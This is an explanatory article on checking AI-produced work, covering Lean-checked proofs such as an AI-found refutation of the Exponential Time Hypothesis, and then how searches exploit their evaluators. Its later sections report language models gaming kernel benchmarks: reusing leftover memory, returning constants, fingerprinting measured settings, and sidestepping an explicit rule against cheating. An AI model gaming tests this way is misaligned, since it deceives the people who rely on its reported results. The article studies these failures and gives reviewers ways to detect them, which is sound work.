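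The new algorithms show that the answer is yes. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input, as the company states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's model found one the same day. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch:

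(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

where m is the number of clauses. The first factor is a fixed power of the formula's size and matters little. In the second, O(…) means "at most some constant times", so the exponent is n times a constant times the fraction log log n / √(log n). To see that this fraction shrinks to zero, take logarithms to base 2 and write s for √(log n). Then log log n = 2 log s, and the fraction becomes 2 log s / s. Since s grows much faster than its logarithm, the fraction eventually falls below any ε one cares to name. Mathematicians write such a running time as 2^o(n).

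### Why running the algorithm would show nothing

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, from 1 at 65,536 variables to 0.5 at 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. The constant hidden in the O multiplies the fraction. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above 10^10,000 variables. A hidden constant of about 12 would put the crossover there. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write such a formula down.

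Running the algorithm, even on a fast machine, would not show that it refutes ETH. It would give correct answers on small formulas, but so does exhaustive search. Timings would not settle the question either, because any finite set of them is compatible with any growth rate on larger formulas. A program that took 2^(n/1,000) steps would need only 1,024 steps on a formula with 10,000 variables, yet it would not refute ETH, because the hypothesis allows a fixed constant as small as 1/1,000. The actual algorithms, which do refute ETH, would be hopelessly slow on the same formula.

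Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat CDCL, the method that practical 3-SAT programs use. CDCL tries values for the variables, and whenever it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the cause. It can be fast on the formulas engineers encounter even though it can be exponentially slow on the worst ones, which are the only ones ETH concerns.

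A proof that a problem is hard if ETH is true remains valid after the refutation, but it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard. The problem may still be hard. As Computational Complexity notes, the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^n time.

### The idea of the algorithm

Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement. Its abstract, which Cook reprints, lists four ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation.

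Sparsification deals with formulas that have too many clauses. Suppose a thousand clauses all begin "x or y or …". If x or y is true, the single clause "x or y" can replace all thousand. If both are false, each clause shrinks to its third alternative. Repeated splits of this kind turn one formula into at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane developed this tool more than twenty years ago.

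The next step makes each variable appear only a few times. The standard method gives every appearance of x its own copy and adds clauses that force the copies to agree. With 100 copies, these are "not x1 or x2", "not x2 or x3" and so on, up to "not x100 or x1". Each copy then appears three times. After sparsification the number of clauses is proportional to n, so the copies increase the number of variables only by a constant factor, and a 2^o(n) running time stays 2^o(n). Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds far more variables, so the new algorithm doesn't speed it up.

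The other two ingredients are algebraic, and they suit both algorithms because both count solutions instead of looking for one. Counting turns a logic problem into arithmetic. For each choice of values, a clause scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm needs the product of these scores. The sum of the products over all 2^n choices is the number of solutions. Adding them one by one would be exhaustive search again, so the algorithm needs a faster way to find the total. Interpolation helps when a quantity is hard to calculate at one setting of a parameter but easier at others, because one can calculate it at enough of the easier settings and reconstruct the rest. Two points are enough to determine a straight line, but a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another, needs more. "Spectral" refers to a matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain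 vectors. For the full argument, Fortnow recommends starting with an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A formal proof begins with a formal statement. Here is a small one in Lean, for the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add (a b : Nat) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ k, b = 2 * k) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
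  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state that if two natural numbers a and b are each twice some natural number, then so is a + b. The proof, which follows the word "by", names the two halves m and n, gives m + n as half of the sum, and uses an automatic routine called omega for the arithmetic. It establishes the theorem for infinitely many pairs of numbers without testing any of them.

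Lean expands these instructions into a complete record of elementary logical steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The omega routine may contain bugs, and the language model that wrote the proof may have made reasoning errors, but the kernel rejects any invalid step, whatever its source. A reviewer has to trust the kernel, but can also check the proof with a second kernel written by other people.

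Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, set out what else to ask in November 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the questions:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Software can do most of the checking for the last three. For instance, Lean can list every axiom (an assumption accepted without proof) that a proof uses, so any convenient axiom the author has added will appear in the list. Ordinary refereeing gives no such guarantee. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) pointed out that a journal article claiming to prove a lower bound of 2^(δn) on the time for SAT, for every δ below 1, relied on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. In Lean, that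 assumption would have had to appear explicitly, as a condition in the theorem or as an axiom.

A proof assistant cannot check that the formal statement matches the informal one, because the informal one exists only in ordinary language. A person has to compare the two, and the formal statement can be misleading. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0. A theorem about differences may therefore hold for a reason its author did not intend.

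Using a formal statement that other people wrote in advance removes much of this risk. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, Torres reports, the Lean community certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge or Claude for the wording. The certification covers only the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, a special case of the generalized one that Alpöge announced.

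### Whether the 3-SAT theorems match the papers

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own formal statement for the 3-SAT result, and statements about running time need many definitions. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). Lautemann's classic proof about randomised algorithms runs a fast algorithm on many inputs and combines the yes-or-no answers with "or". The combined calculation is so obviously fast that Fortnow didn't mention its speed when he wrote up the proof in 2025. A Lean version must prove that it is fast on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical computer, and Fortnow found this very complicated. The proof also needs n^k · 2^(−n) to be less than 1. With k = 3 that fails for every n from 2 to 9, so short inputs need separate treatment. After Fortnow drafted the post but before he published it, OpenAI released a Lean proof of another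 theorem in this area, and he added that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post.

A poor choice of definition can make a running-time theorem worthless. OpenAI's formal theorem allows the running time an extra factor polynomial in the input's length. Suppose the definitions had padded each formula with 2^n blank symbols. The input would then be more than 2^n symbols long, and exhaustive search would take only polynomial time in that length. Lean would accept the proof, but we would learn nothing about 3-SAT from the theorem. A reader can rule this out by checking how the file encodes a formula. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article based on OpenAI's published scope document and source statements, reports that the theorem covers formulas in a canonical encoding.

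The same article points out that the exponent contains log log n in OpenAI's paper but (log log n)² in its Lean theorem. OpenAI acknowledges in the scope document that the paper's bound is sharper, and Computational Complexity also notes the difference. The table compares the two fractions that multiply n, without the hidden constants.

| Number of variables | Fraction in the paper | Fraction in the Lean theorem |
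|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 2^1,024 | 0.31 | 3.13 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 2^1,048,576 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The Lean bound is much weaker at every size in the table. Its fraction rises at first, but it also shrinks to zero eventually. With s = √(log n) as before, the fraction equals 4(log s)² / s, and s grows faster than (log s)². The Lean theorem therefore refutes ETH, as the paper's theorem does. Only the written proof supports the sharper bound that OpenAI announced.

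Both Lean proofs also count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer. This difference is harmless for ETH too, because even if moving from one machine to the other squared the number of steps, the exponent would only double, and twice a quantity that is small compared with n is still small compared with n. Novaknown reports that Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, noticed on the day of the announcement that the papers converted between the two machines only informally. By 6 November he had published checks that closed the gap for both companies. Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs. Some steps remain in prose, and the checks use modified copies of the companies' files.

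Anthropic says in its paper that AI models wrote the Lean proof, that other instances of the same models reviewed it, and that models also compared it with the printed proof. In its notes for readers of the code, Anthropic warns that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Instances of the same model could easily share a misreading, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. But Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could read it, and Totó Busnello has read both companies' formal statements by hand, though without comparing them with the papers.

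### Who examined the result

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its proof, and Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Novaknown, drawing on reporting in Science magazine, says that they took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. The first version of the proof was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. The three opened a public examination on 26 October, warning that "our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim." Busnello and Toledo posted their findings there. By late November the three had issued no report of their own, but they had proposed an online meeting before the end of the year and were asking other researchers what form it should take. Impagliazzo told Science that for him the result was "not 100% certain".

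Complexity theorists have reasons to be slow to accept new proofs. László Babai's fast algorithm for graph isomorphism (deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels) stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it. According to an update to *babais result still a breakthrough* (2017), Babai first weakened the claimed running time and then restored the original claim. No proof assistant had checked the algorithm. If the proof had been written in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the flawed step.

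The kernel doesn't give reviewers an understanding of a proof, and checking it by hand doesn't always do so either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser, Michael Sipser, then stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper went online in a similar condition, labelled as understood by humans in "some parts".

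Within days, Kintali and O'Donnell posted their own proofs, both aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. Kintali proves that for every fixed ε > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps, up to a polynomial factor. This is exactly a "yes" to Williams's question, so a reader can compare the theorem with the hypothesis without dealing with double logarithms. Bernardo Subercaseaux found that the result also gives a slightly faster way for ordinary machines to simulate ones that can guess.

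In late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that ETH is false, which they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore approaches and formalise sketches. At about the same time, Novaknown wrote that no person had confirmed either company's proof. That matters less now that there is a short alternative, because a specialist who has worked through the 18 pages no longer needs the original manuscripts to establish that ETH is false.

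The experts' earlier belief in ETH was a good reason to check the proof carefully, but it is not evidence against a proof that has passed those checks. That belief may also help explain why people had not found the algorithm. When an OpenAI model disproved another conjecture, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress on it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

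### Kakeya sets: from examples to proofs

AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets are grid constructions that contain a line in every direction. A program can check such a construction completely for a single value of the prime p. When p = 5, the three-dimensional grid has 125 points and 31 directions, and the program looks for a complete line in each direction and counts the points in the set. For a general prime p, there are p² + p + 1 directions.

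Georgiev and colleagues wanted constructions for infinitely many primes, but they could check their formula for the size in three dimensions against computed sizes at only some of them. If they had already known that the size was a cubic polynomial in p, checking four primes would have been enough, because four exact values determine a cubic's four coefficients. Without that knowledge, a formula that matched at a dozen primes could still fail at the next.

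A proof removes this doubt, but it may itself be wrong. AlphaProof had turned a three-dimensional argument into Lean, so people only had to read the formal statement. They had to check the whole proof themselves in four dimensions, where the argument was hardest.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two very large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can do it with a smaller power of n. A finite scheme can prove an upper bound on the exponent. Strassen's seven products for 2 × 2 matrices, applied repeatedly to smaller blocks, show that the exponent is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81. AlphaEvolve's 48 products for 4 × 4 matrices lower this bound to log₄ 48, or about 2.79. A reviewer can confirm both figures from the lists of coefficients.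 No such list can show that every possible method needs at least n^2.25 operations, so the lower bound depends entirely on a proof.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside check of the Lean version. The auditors independently rebuilt its 592 files and ran the result through two checkers, one written in C++ and one in Rust, and both accepted it.

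The auditors also examined another theorem in the same paper, on deciding whether a list contains a repeated item. OpenAI had proved in Lean that a certain type of algebraic network needs more than a linear number of parts for this task, but it had not formalised the step from these networks to ordinary logic circuits. The auditors formalised that step, then proved that networks of moderate size can do the task. This rules out the possibility that the theorem holds only because no network of any size can do the task, which would make it uninformative.

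### Sign errors and encryption standards

Many AI-written proofs have no formal version. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, and about 45% of them have checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A wrong sign is easy to overlook on paper, but in a formal proof the kernel would reject any step that it made invalid. The kernel would still accept a wrong sign in the theorem's own statement if the proof established the altered theorem.

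Even when a theorem is correctly stated and proved, its practical consequences can be hard to judge. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, with Lean-checked proofs, on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. One presents a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is only somewhat slower than polynomial time. Whether this endangers the US cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on the lattices and key sizes they use.

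A panel of cryptographers addressed that question in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the algorithm does not break either standard, and they advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. They also expect the attack to improve, based on their experience with earlier attacks rather than on any theorem in the four papers.

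## Finding out whether the search exploited its evaluator

Most engineering searches use an evaluator that runs each candidate on a few inputs, compares the results with those of a trusted program and measures how long the candidate takes. This is a much weaker check than a proof assistant provides. A candidate that passes without doing the intended task is an evaluator exploit. Developers have sometimes published exploits as record results and learned of the fault from outsiders.

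### How selection finds a gap

A search can find an exploit without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose half of a program's real inputs have an even length and half have an odd length, but the evaluator happens to use two even lengths and one odd. A change that makes the program 20% faster on even lengths and 20% slower on odd ones gains nothing on average in practice. In the evaluator, its average gain is (20 + 20 − 20) / 3, or about 7%, so the selection rule keeps it. The next round starts from this program and may add another similar change.

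Repeating the measurements won't reveal the exploit, because the program really is faster on those three lengths. Repetition can reveal the winner's curse, where the top score is partly luck.

An exploit can look like a brilliant discovery because both score far above everything else and may contain code that an expert would not write. AlphaDev's three-item sort was correct even though it seemed to lack a necessary instruction. A program that exploits its evaluator by skipping most of its calculation also seems to lack something, and a reviewer can tell it apart from a correct program only with a test that depends on the missing part.

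An early example is GenProg, an automatic bug-repair system from the late 2000s that deleted, inserted or swapped statements in faulty C programs until they passed a set of tests. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues at MIT re-examined the repairs in 2015 and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105. Some test scripts had checked only that the program exited normally and had ignored its output. With proper checks, GenProg had passing repairs for only 18 bugs. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting functionality that makes a test fail is an easy way to pass if no other test depends on it. Qi and colleagues also built a system called Kali that could only delete functionality, and it correctly fixed at least as many bugs as GenProg had.

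### The AI CUDA Engineer

A GPU kernel is a short program that runs in parallel on a graphics chip. Neural networks spend most of their running time in such kernels, so faster ones save a lot of money. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models first translate an operation from PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, into a CUDA kernel. The evaluator compares the kernel's results with PyTorch's. An evolutionary search then tries to make the kernel faster by showing the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompting them for better ones.

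The team tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 neural network tasks. It matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. The reported speed-up was 50 times or more for a few operations. The company also released over 17,000 kernels, which it described as verified.

Outside users ran the kernels themselves and within days found that one listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch was about 3 times slower. The evaluator had run PyTorch's version before the new kernel. When a program requests GPU memory, it can receive a block that an earlier calculation has released, with the old numbers still in it. Here the old numbers were PyTorch's result, so a kernel that left the block unchanged appeared to have calculated the correct result. When users ran the new kernel first, the memory didn't contain PyTorch's result, and the kernel failed the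 check.

In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and strengthened its evaluation code.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter benchmark that the team published later, which tests each kernel with several input shapes and several sets of starting values. The team also ran a new version of their search on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. After they excluded tasks with design flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times.

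One excluded task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its main diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. This only requires multiplying each row of the ordinary matrix by one number, which takes n² multiplications for n × n matrices. The PyTorch version treated the diagonal matrix like any other, which takes about n³ multiplications. The search's kernel scaled the rows instead and ran 51 times faster. Its answer and timing were right, but a programmer could have gotten most of that speedup by rewriting one line of the PyTorch code.

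Another excluded task performs a long calculation that includes softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The list in this task has only one number, so softmax always returns 1 and the final output is the same for every input. The search's kernel contains loops for the earlier calculation, but it doesn't use their result and just writes the constant. Compilers usually remove code whose result is never used, which probably explains most of the 124-fold speed-up. A reviewer who read only the loops would think the kernel performed the calculation.

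The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects cheating, but also slow baselines and tasks whose answer needed no calculation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, repaired many such tasks, including ones where softmax always returned 1.

Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia later examined part of Sakana's archive in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). For each of 59 KernelBench problems, they had a language model review the archive's kernels, starting with the fastest and moving to the next whenever it rejected one. The model reviewed 450 kernels in all and accepted one for each of 52 problems. By Sakana's own timings, the accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch, so the search did produce real but modest improvements.

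### Conditions tested at some points, and tolerances

Evaluators for mathematical searches have similar gaps. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can calculate its value at only finitely many points. The search could find functions that were positive at those points but not everywhere.

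For example, the function (x − 1)(x − 2) is zero at 1 and 2 and positive at every other whole number. An evaluator that checks only whole numbers would accept it as never negative, but at 1.5 it equals −0.25. A finer grid shrinks the gaps between tested points but doesn't remove them. Requiring a safety margin can rule out negative values in those gaps. If the slope never exceeds L in size and the tested points are a distance h apart, every point between them is within h/2 of a tested one, so a function that is at least Lh/2 at every tested point can't be negative between them.

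Getting such details right can take longer than the search. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another mathematical project that used AlphaEvolve, the researchers spent most of their time adjusting the evaluator until it matched what they wanted to prove.

Kernel evaluators also have to allow some error. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A typical evaluator accepts a kernel's output y′ in place of the reference output y if every element satisfies

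|y′ − y| ≤ a + b·|y′|,

where a and b are small tolerances. KernelBench sets both to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. If the correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns nothing but zeros passes the 16-bit test. Lange and colleagues removed tasks with outputs in this range for that reason.

Even when a kernel's outputs look sensible, small errors can matter once it is part of a larger model. In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) put 1,160 published kernels that had passed the tolerance test into 13 working models, one kernel at a time. In 55% of the 2,739 replacements, at least one of the model's final outputs changed. Usually very few changed, with a median of 0.07% of outputs, and in 95% of replacements accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point.

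In 11 replacements, however, accuracy fell by more than 50 points. In the worst case, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-E4B fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would give about 25%. In one set-up, three kernels for the model's last layer had all passed the tolerance test, but one left accuracy unchanged while the other two each reduced it by 59.5 points. The tolerance test is therefore a reasonable first filter, but someone who wants to use a kernel in a model also has to test the model.

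### Benchmark fingerprinting

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often a search adapts to its benchmark when nobody asks it to. Gallego gave three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) 22 kernel-writing tasks for Apple chips, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. In each run, a model revised a kernel for 10 to 15 rounds, and the search kept a new version only if it scored higher on the measured settings. Gallego then tested the winning kernel on a setting the search had never run, such as a new problem size or a different prime modulus.

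Of 65 runs, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured settings. On the held-out setting, 16 of those 53 kernels (30%) gave wrong results or were less than 5% faster than the starting kernel. The failure rate was similar in the two suites, at 9 of 32 in cryptography and 7 of 21 in scientific computing.

Many of the winning kernels detected the benchmark's settings, which Gallego calls fingerprinting. He distinguishes four types of failure, shown here with an example of each. Speeds are relative to the starting kernel.

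| What the kernel does | Cases among the 16 | Speed, measured settings | Speed, held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs tuned code for measured settings and neglected code for others | 9 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Contains wrong code that the measured settings never run | 2 | 36.5× | wrong results |
| Has special code for a held-out setting that the task description gave away | 0 (passes the test) | 10.4× | 15.7× |
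| Uses a method that suits only the statistics of the measured inputs | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |

The remaining two failures came from kernels that were real improvements. On the held-out setting, the starting kernel was already limited by how fast the chip could move data, so no kernel could have been much faster. Gallego classifies 11 of the 16 failures as gamed, 3 as overfitted and these 2 as benign.

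One of the 11 cases counted as gaming could just as well be called overfitting. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine, which made the measured setting 2.1 times as fast. The held-out setting, which used the subroutine 15 times per thread instead of 3, ran out of the chip's fastest storage and slowed to about a third of its original speed. The new code has no branch that recognises the benchmark, and the model's written reasoning never mentions the slower setting. In other runs the tuning was plainly deliberate. GPT-5.5, for example, justified a special case for size 256 by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known".

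The 30% figure understates fingerprinting because some kernels passed by using disclosed information. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and models wrote code specifically for it. When Gallego reran the tasks without that information, the special code disappeared. In one case, the kernel's held-out speed dropped from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times.

The exact rate is uncertain because Gallego used a single chip and ran each combination of task and model once. When he repeated three of the Claude runs, one gave the same benign result, another failed in the same way with different code, and the subroutine case did not recur.

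Telling the model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. One of Gallego's task descriptions forbade building the benchmark's values into the code as constants. The winning kernel stayed within this rule by reading the value at run time and branching on it. When Hari and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with explicit instructions against gaming, the number of attempts that their reviewing model flagged as gaming fell from 35 to 19 in one configuration but rose from 50 to 95 in another.

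### A procedure for the reviewer

Reviewers can start by comparing the reported running time with the shortest time the hardware allows, since this requires no access to the code. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the calculation takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the matrices to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. The larger figure is the limit, and Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab advises treating any faster result as a sign that something is wrong. A legitimate kernel could in principle beat this limit with a method like Strassen's, which needs fewer operations, so a faster result calls for a closer look but doesn't prove an exploit.

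The alarm also misses most exploits. Hari and colleagues flagged kernels that ran more than 10% faster than the limit, but few kernels were that fast. On their 59 problems, the limit averaged about 7.5 times PyTorch's speed, so a kernel could skip part of its work and appear several times faster than PyTorch without setting off the alarm. Their language-model reviewer caught many more cases, such as kernels that returned a constant or left out a step. Without this filtering, one agent's average speed-up would have been 5.34 times instead of 2.85. Those figures depend on the reviewing model's judgement, which may be wrong.

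Next, the reviewer can change the order of the runs, as Sakana's users did, or fill the output memory with meaningless values before each run, which serves the same purpose. Neither change exposes a kernel that reuses its own saved answers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* when their coding agents reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. The evaluator kept its inputs at the same memory addresses in every repetition, so the kernel did the calculation once, stored the answer and returned it whenever it was given the same address again.

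Fresh inputs in every repetition, stored at new addresses, would make such a kernel either do the work again or return a wrong answer. Varying the kind of input also helps. The Stanford lab added random numbers from several distributions, including ones with more extreme values, because tests that draw only from the usual bell curve can miss errors. But new numbers don't help if the correct answer is always the same, as in the softmax task, or if the tolerance is wide enough to accept a wrong one. New numbers also leave the problem size unchanged, so a kernel that checks for size 256 still passes.

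The reviewer has to read the code, beginning with its branch conditions. A simple text search for conditions that compare a setting with a fixed value found every explicit fingerprint in Gallego's two suites. Some of these conditions are legitimate, so the reviewer must check whether each one follows from the task. Luo and colleagues accepted a kernel that was 1,101 times as fast as the PyTorch version, although nobody on the team read its code. The kernel selects the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens (pieces of text) from a sequence. If the sequence has 2,048 tokens or fewer, it returns all of them without calculating any scores. This shortcut is always correct, because the selection would include every token anyway. It applied in 69 of the 128 test cases, and the PyTorch version calculated all the scores even in those. A condition such as "if the size is 256" has no comparable justification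 unless the code for other sizes is also good.

Reading the code also misses some problems. Gallego's text search could not find the slow subroutine, which had no new branch, or a constant that was off by 5 parts in 2^33 (about 8.6 billion). Language models can read more code than people, but they make mistakes too. Lange and colleagues trained prompts for three automatic kernel reviewers, which judged correctness accurately in 73% to 82% of cases. Fixed rules work for cruder exploits. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write kernels, and the researchers added such rules after finding that the model could copy the PyTorch code it was meant to replace.

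The last check is to run the winner on held-out settings and measure both correctness and speed. In Gallego's study, eight of the nine kernels that neglected the unmeasured settings gave right answers but ran slower than the original, so testing correctness alone would have missed them. Lange and colleagues found that some of their simpler kernels lost speed on new input shapes, while a more complex one kept its advantage.

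The held-out settings should be hard to guess. Gallego's sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed kernels that had special code for powers of two, which a held-out size that was itself a power of two might not have done. Reviewers still need to explain any failure, because a benign failure looks the same in the results as a mild case of gaming.

A held-out test also loses its value if its results go back into the search. Suppose the test uses N settings drawn at random from those that will occur in practice, and scores span a range of width B. For one program chosen in advance, the chance that its test score exceeds its true average by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²), by a standard inequality due to Hoeffding. If the search receives k bits of feedback from the test, it could have arrived at up to 2^(k+1) different programs. Adding up the chances for all of them, setting the total to β and solving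 for r gives Gallego's bound:

r = B · √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ).

After ten rounds in which the search receives only whether the new program beat the old one, k is 10. With three settings and β = 5%, r is 1.33B, which guarantees nothing because no score can be wrong by more than B. To reduce r to a tenth of B, the test would need about 530 settings, or about 67,000 if the search receives detailed timings, as it did in Gallego's experiments. For a program that the search never tuned to the test, about 150 settings would be enough. These are worst-case guarantees, so a smaller test may still catch a bad kernel, as Gallego's single held-out settings often did. But passing on one new setting is weak evidence about all the others.

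## Re-measuring claimed gains: discovered optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that updates a neural network's weights during training. Reviewers can check a GPU kernel by comparing its output with a trusted program's, but an optimizer has no correct output to compare. They instead judge it by whether it reaches a lower loss (a measure of the network's errors) than other optimizers for the same data or computing time. The result varies between runs because each run starts from different random weights and uses the data in a different order. Reviewers therefore have to rerun a discovered optimizer on new random seeds and larger networks, against a baseline tuned just as carefully. Outside groups have done this for two optimizers from Google, Lion and VeLO, and many of the claimed speed-ups shrank or disappeared.

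### The winner's curse

Suppose a search tries N optimizers that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and scores each with a single training run. Each score is the true accuracy plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The chance that one candidate's noise exceeds t·s is roughly e^(−t²/2), so about N·e^(−t²/2) candidates exceed it. The top score lies near the level that only one candidate exceeds:

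N · e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln N).

The best candidate therefore looks better than the baseline by roughly s·√(2 ln N), although it is no better. With 10,000 candidates and noise of 0.2 percentage points, the formula gives 0.2 × 4.29 = 0.86 points. This estimate is a little too high because the chance of a large error is smaller than e^(−t²/2). The exact expected maximum of 10,000 normal draws is 3.85 standard deviations, so the actual inflation is 0.77 points.

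Retraining the winner with new seeds removes the winner's curse, because the new noise is unrelated to why the search picked that candidate. This noise averages zero, so the expected gain from noise alone drops from 0.77 points to zero. One new run still has noise of 0.2 points, but the average of five has only 0.09, so five runs would easily reveal a real gain of 0.77. The curse returns if the reviewer reruns the top 20 candidates once each and reports the best score. If all 20 are equally good, that score is on average 0.37 points too high, so the final figure has to come from runs that played no part in choosing the winner.

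Real candidates differ in quality, so suppose their true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The top-scoring candidate of 10,000 will then score about 0.86 points above the average. About 0.17 points of that gain is real and the rest is luck, so the score exaggerates the improvement fivefold.

### How Google found Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for optimizers written as short programs. Each program takes the weights, their gradients (how fast the loss changes with each weight), a learning rate that scales the steps, and two memory variables. It returns a change for every weight. Each line applies one of 45 mathematical functions, and a program can have any number of lines.

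The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW, the standard optimizer. In each cycle it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, inserted, deleted or altered one line of the copy, and discarded the oldest program. To score a program, the software trained a small network for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs in about three days on 100 chips. Nearly 90% duplicated the calculations of earlier programs and were recognised without being run, which left 20,000 to 30,000 to score. If that many programs were all equally good, random variation would still make the best score about four standard deviations too high.

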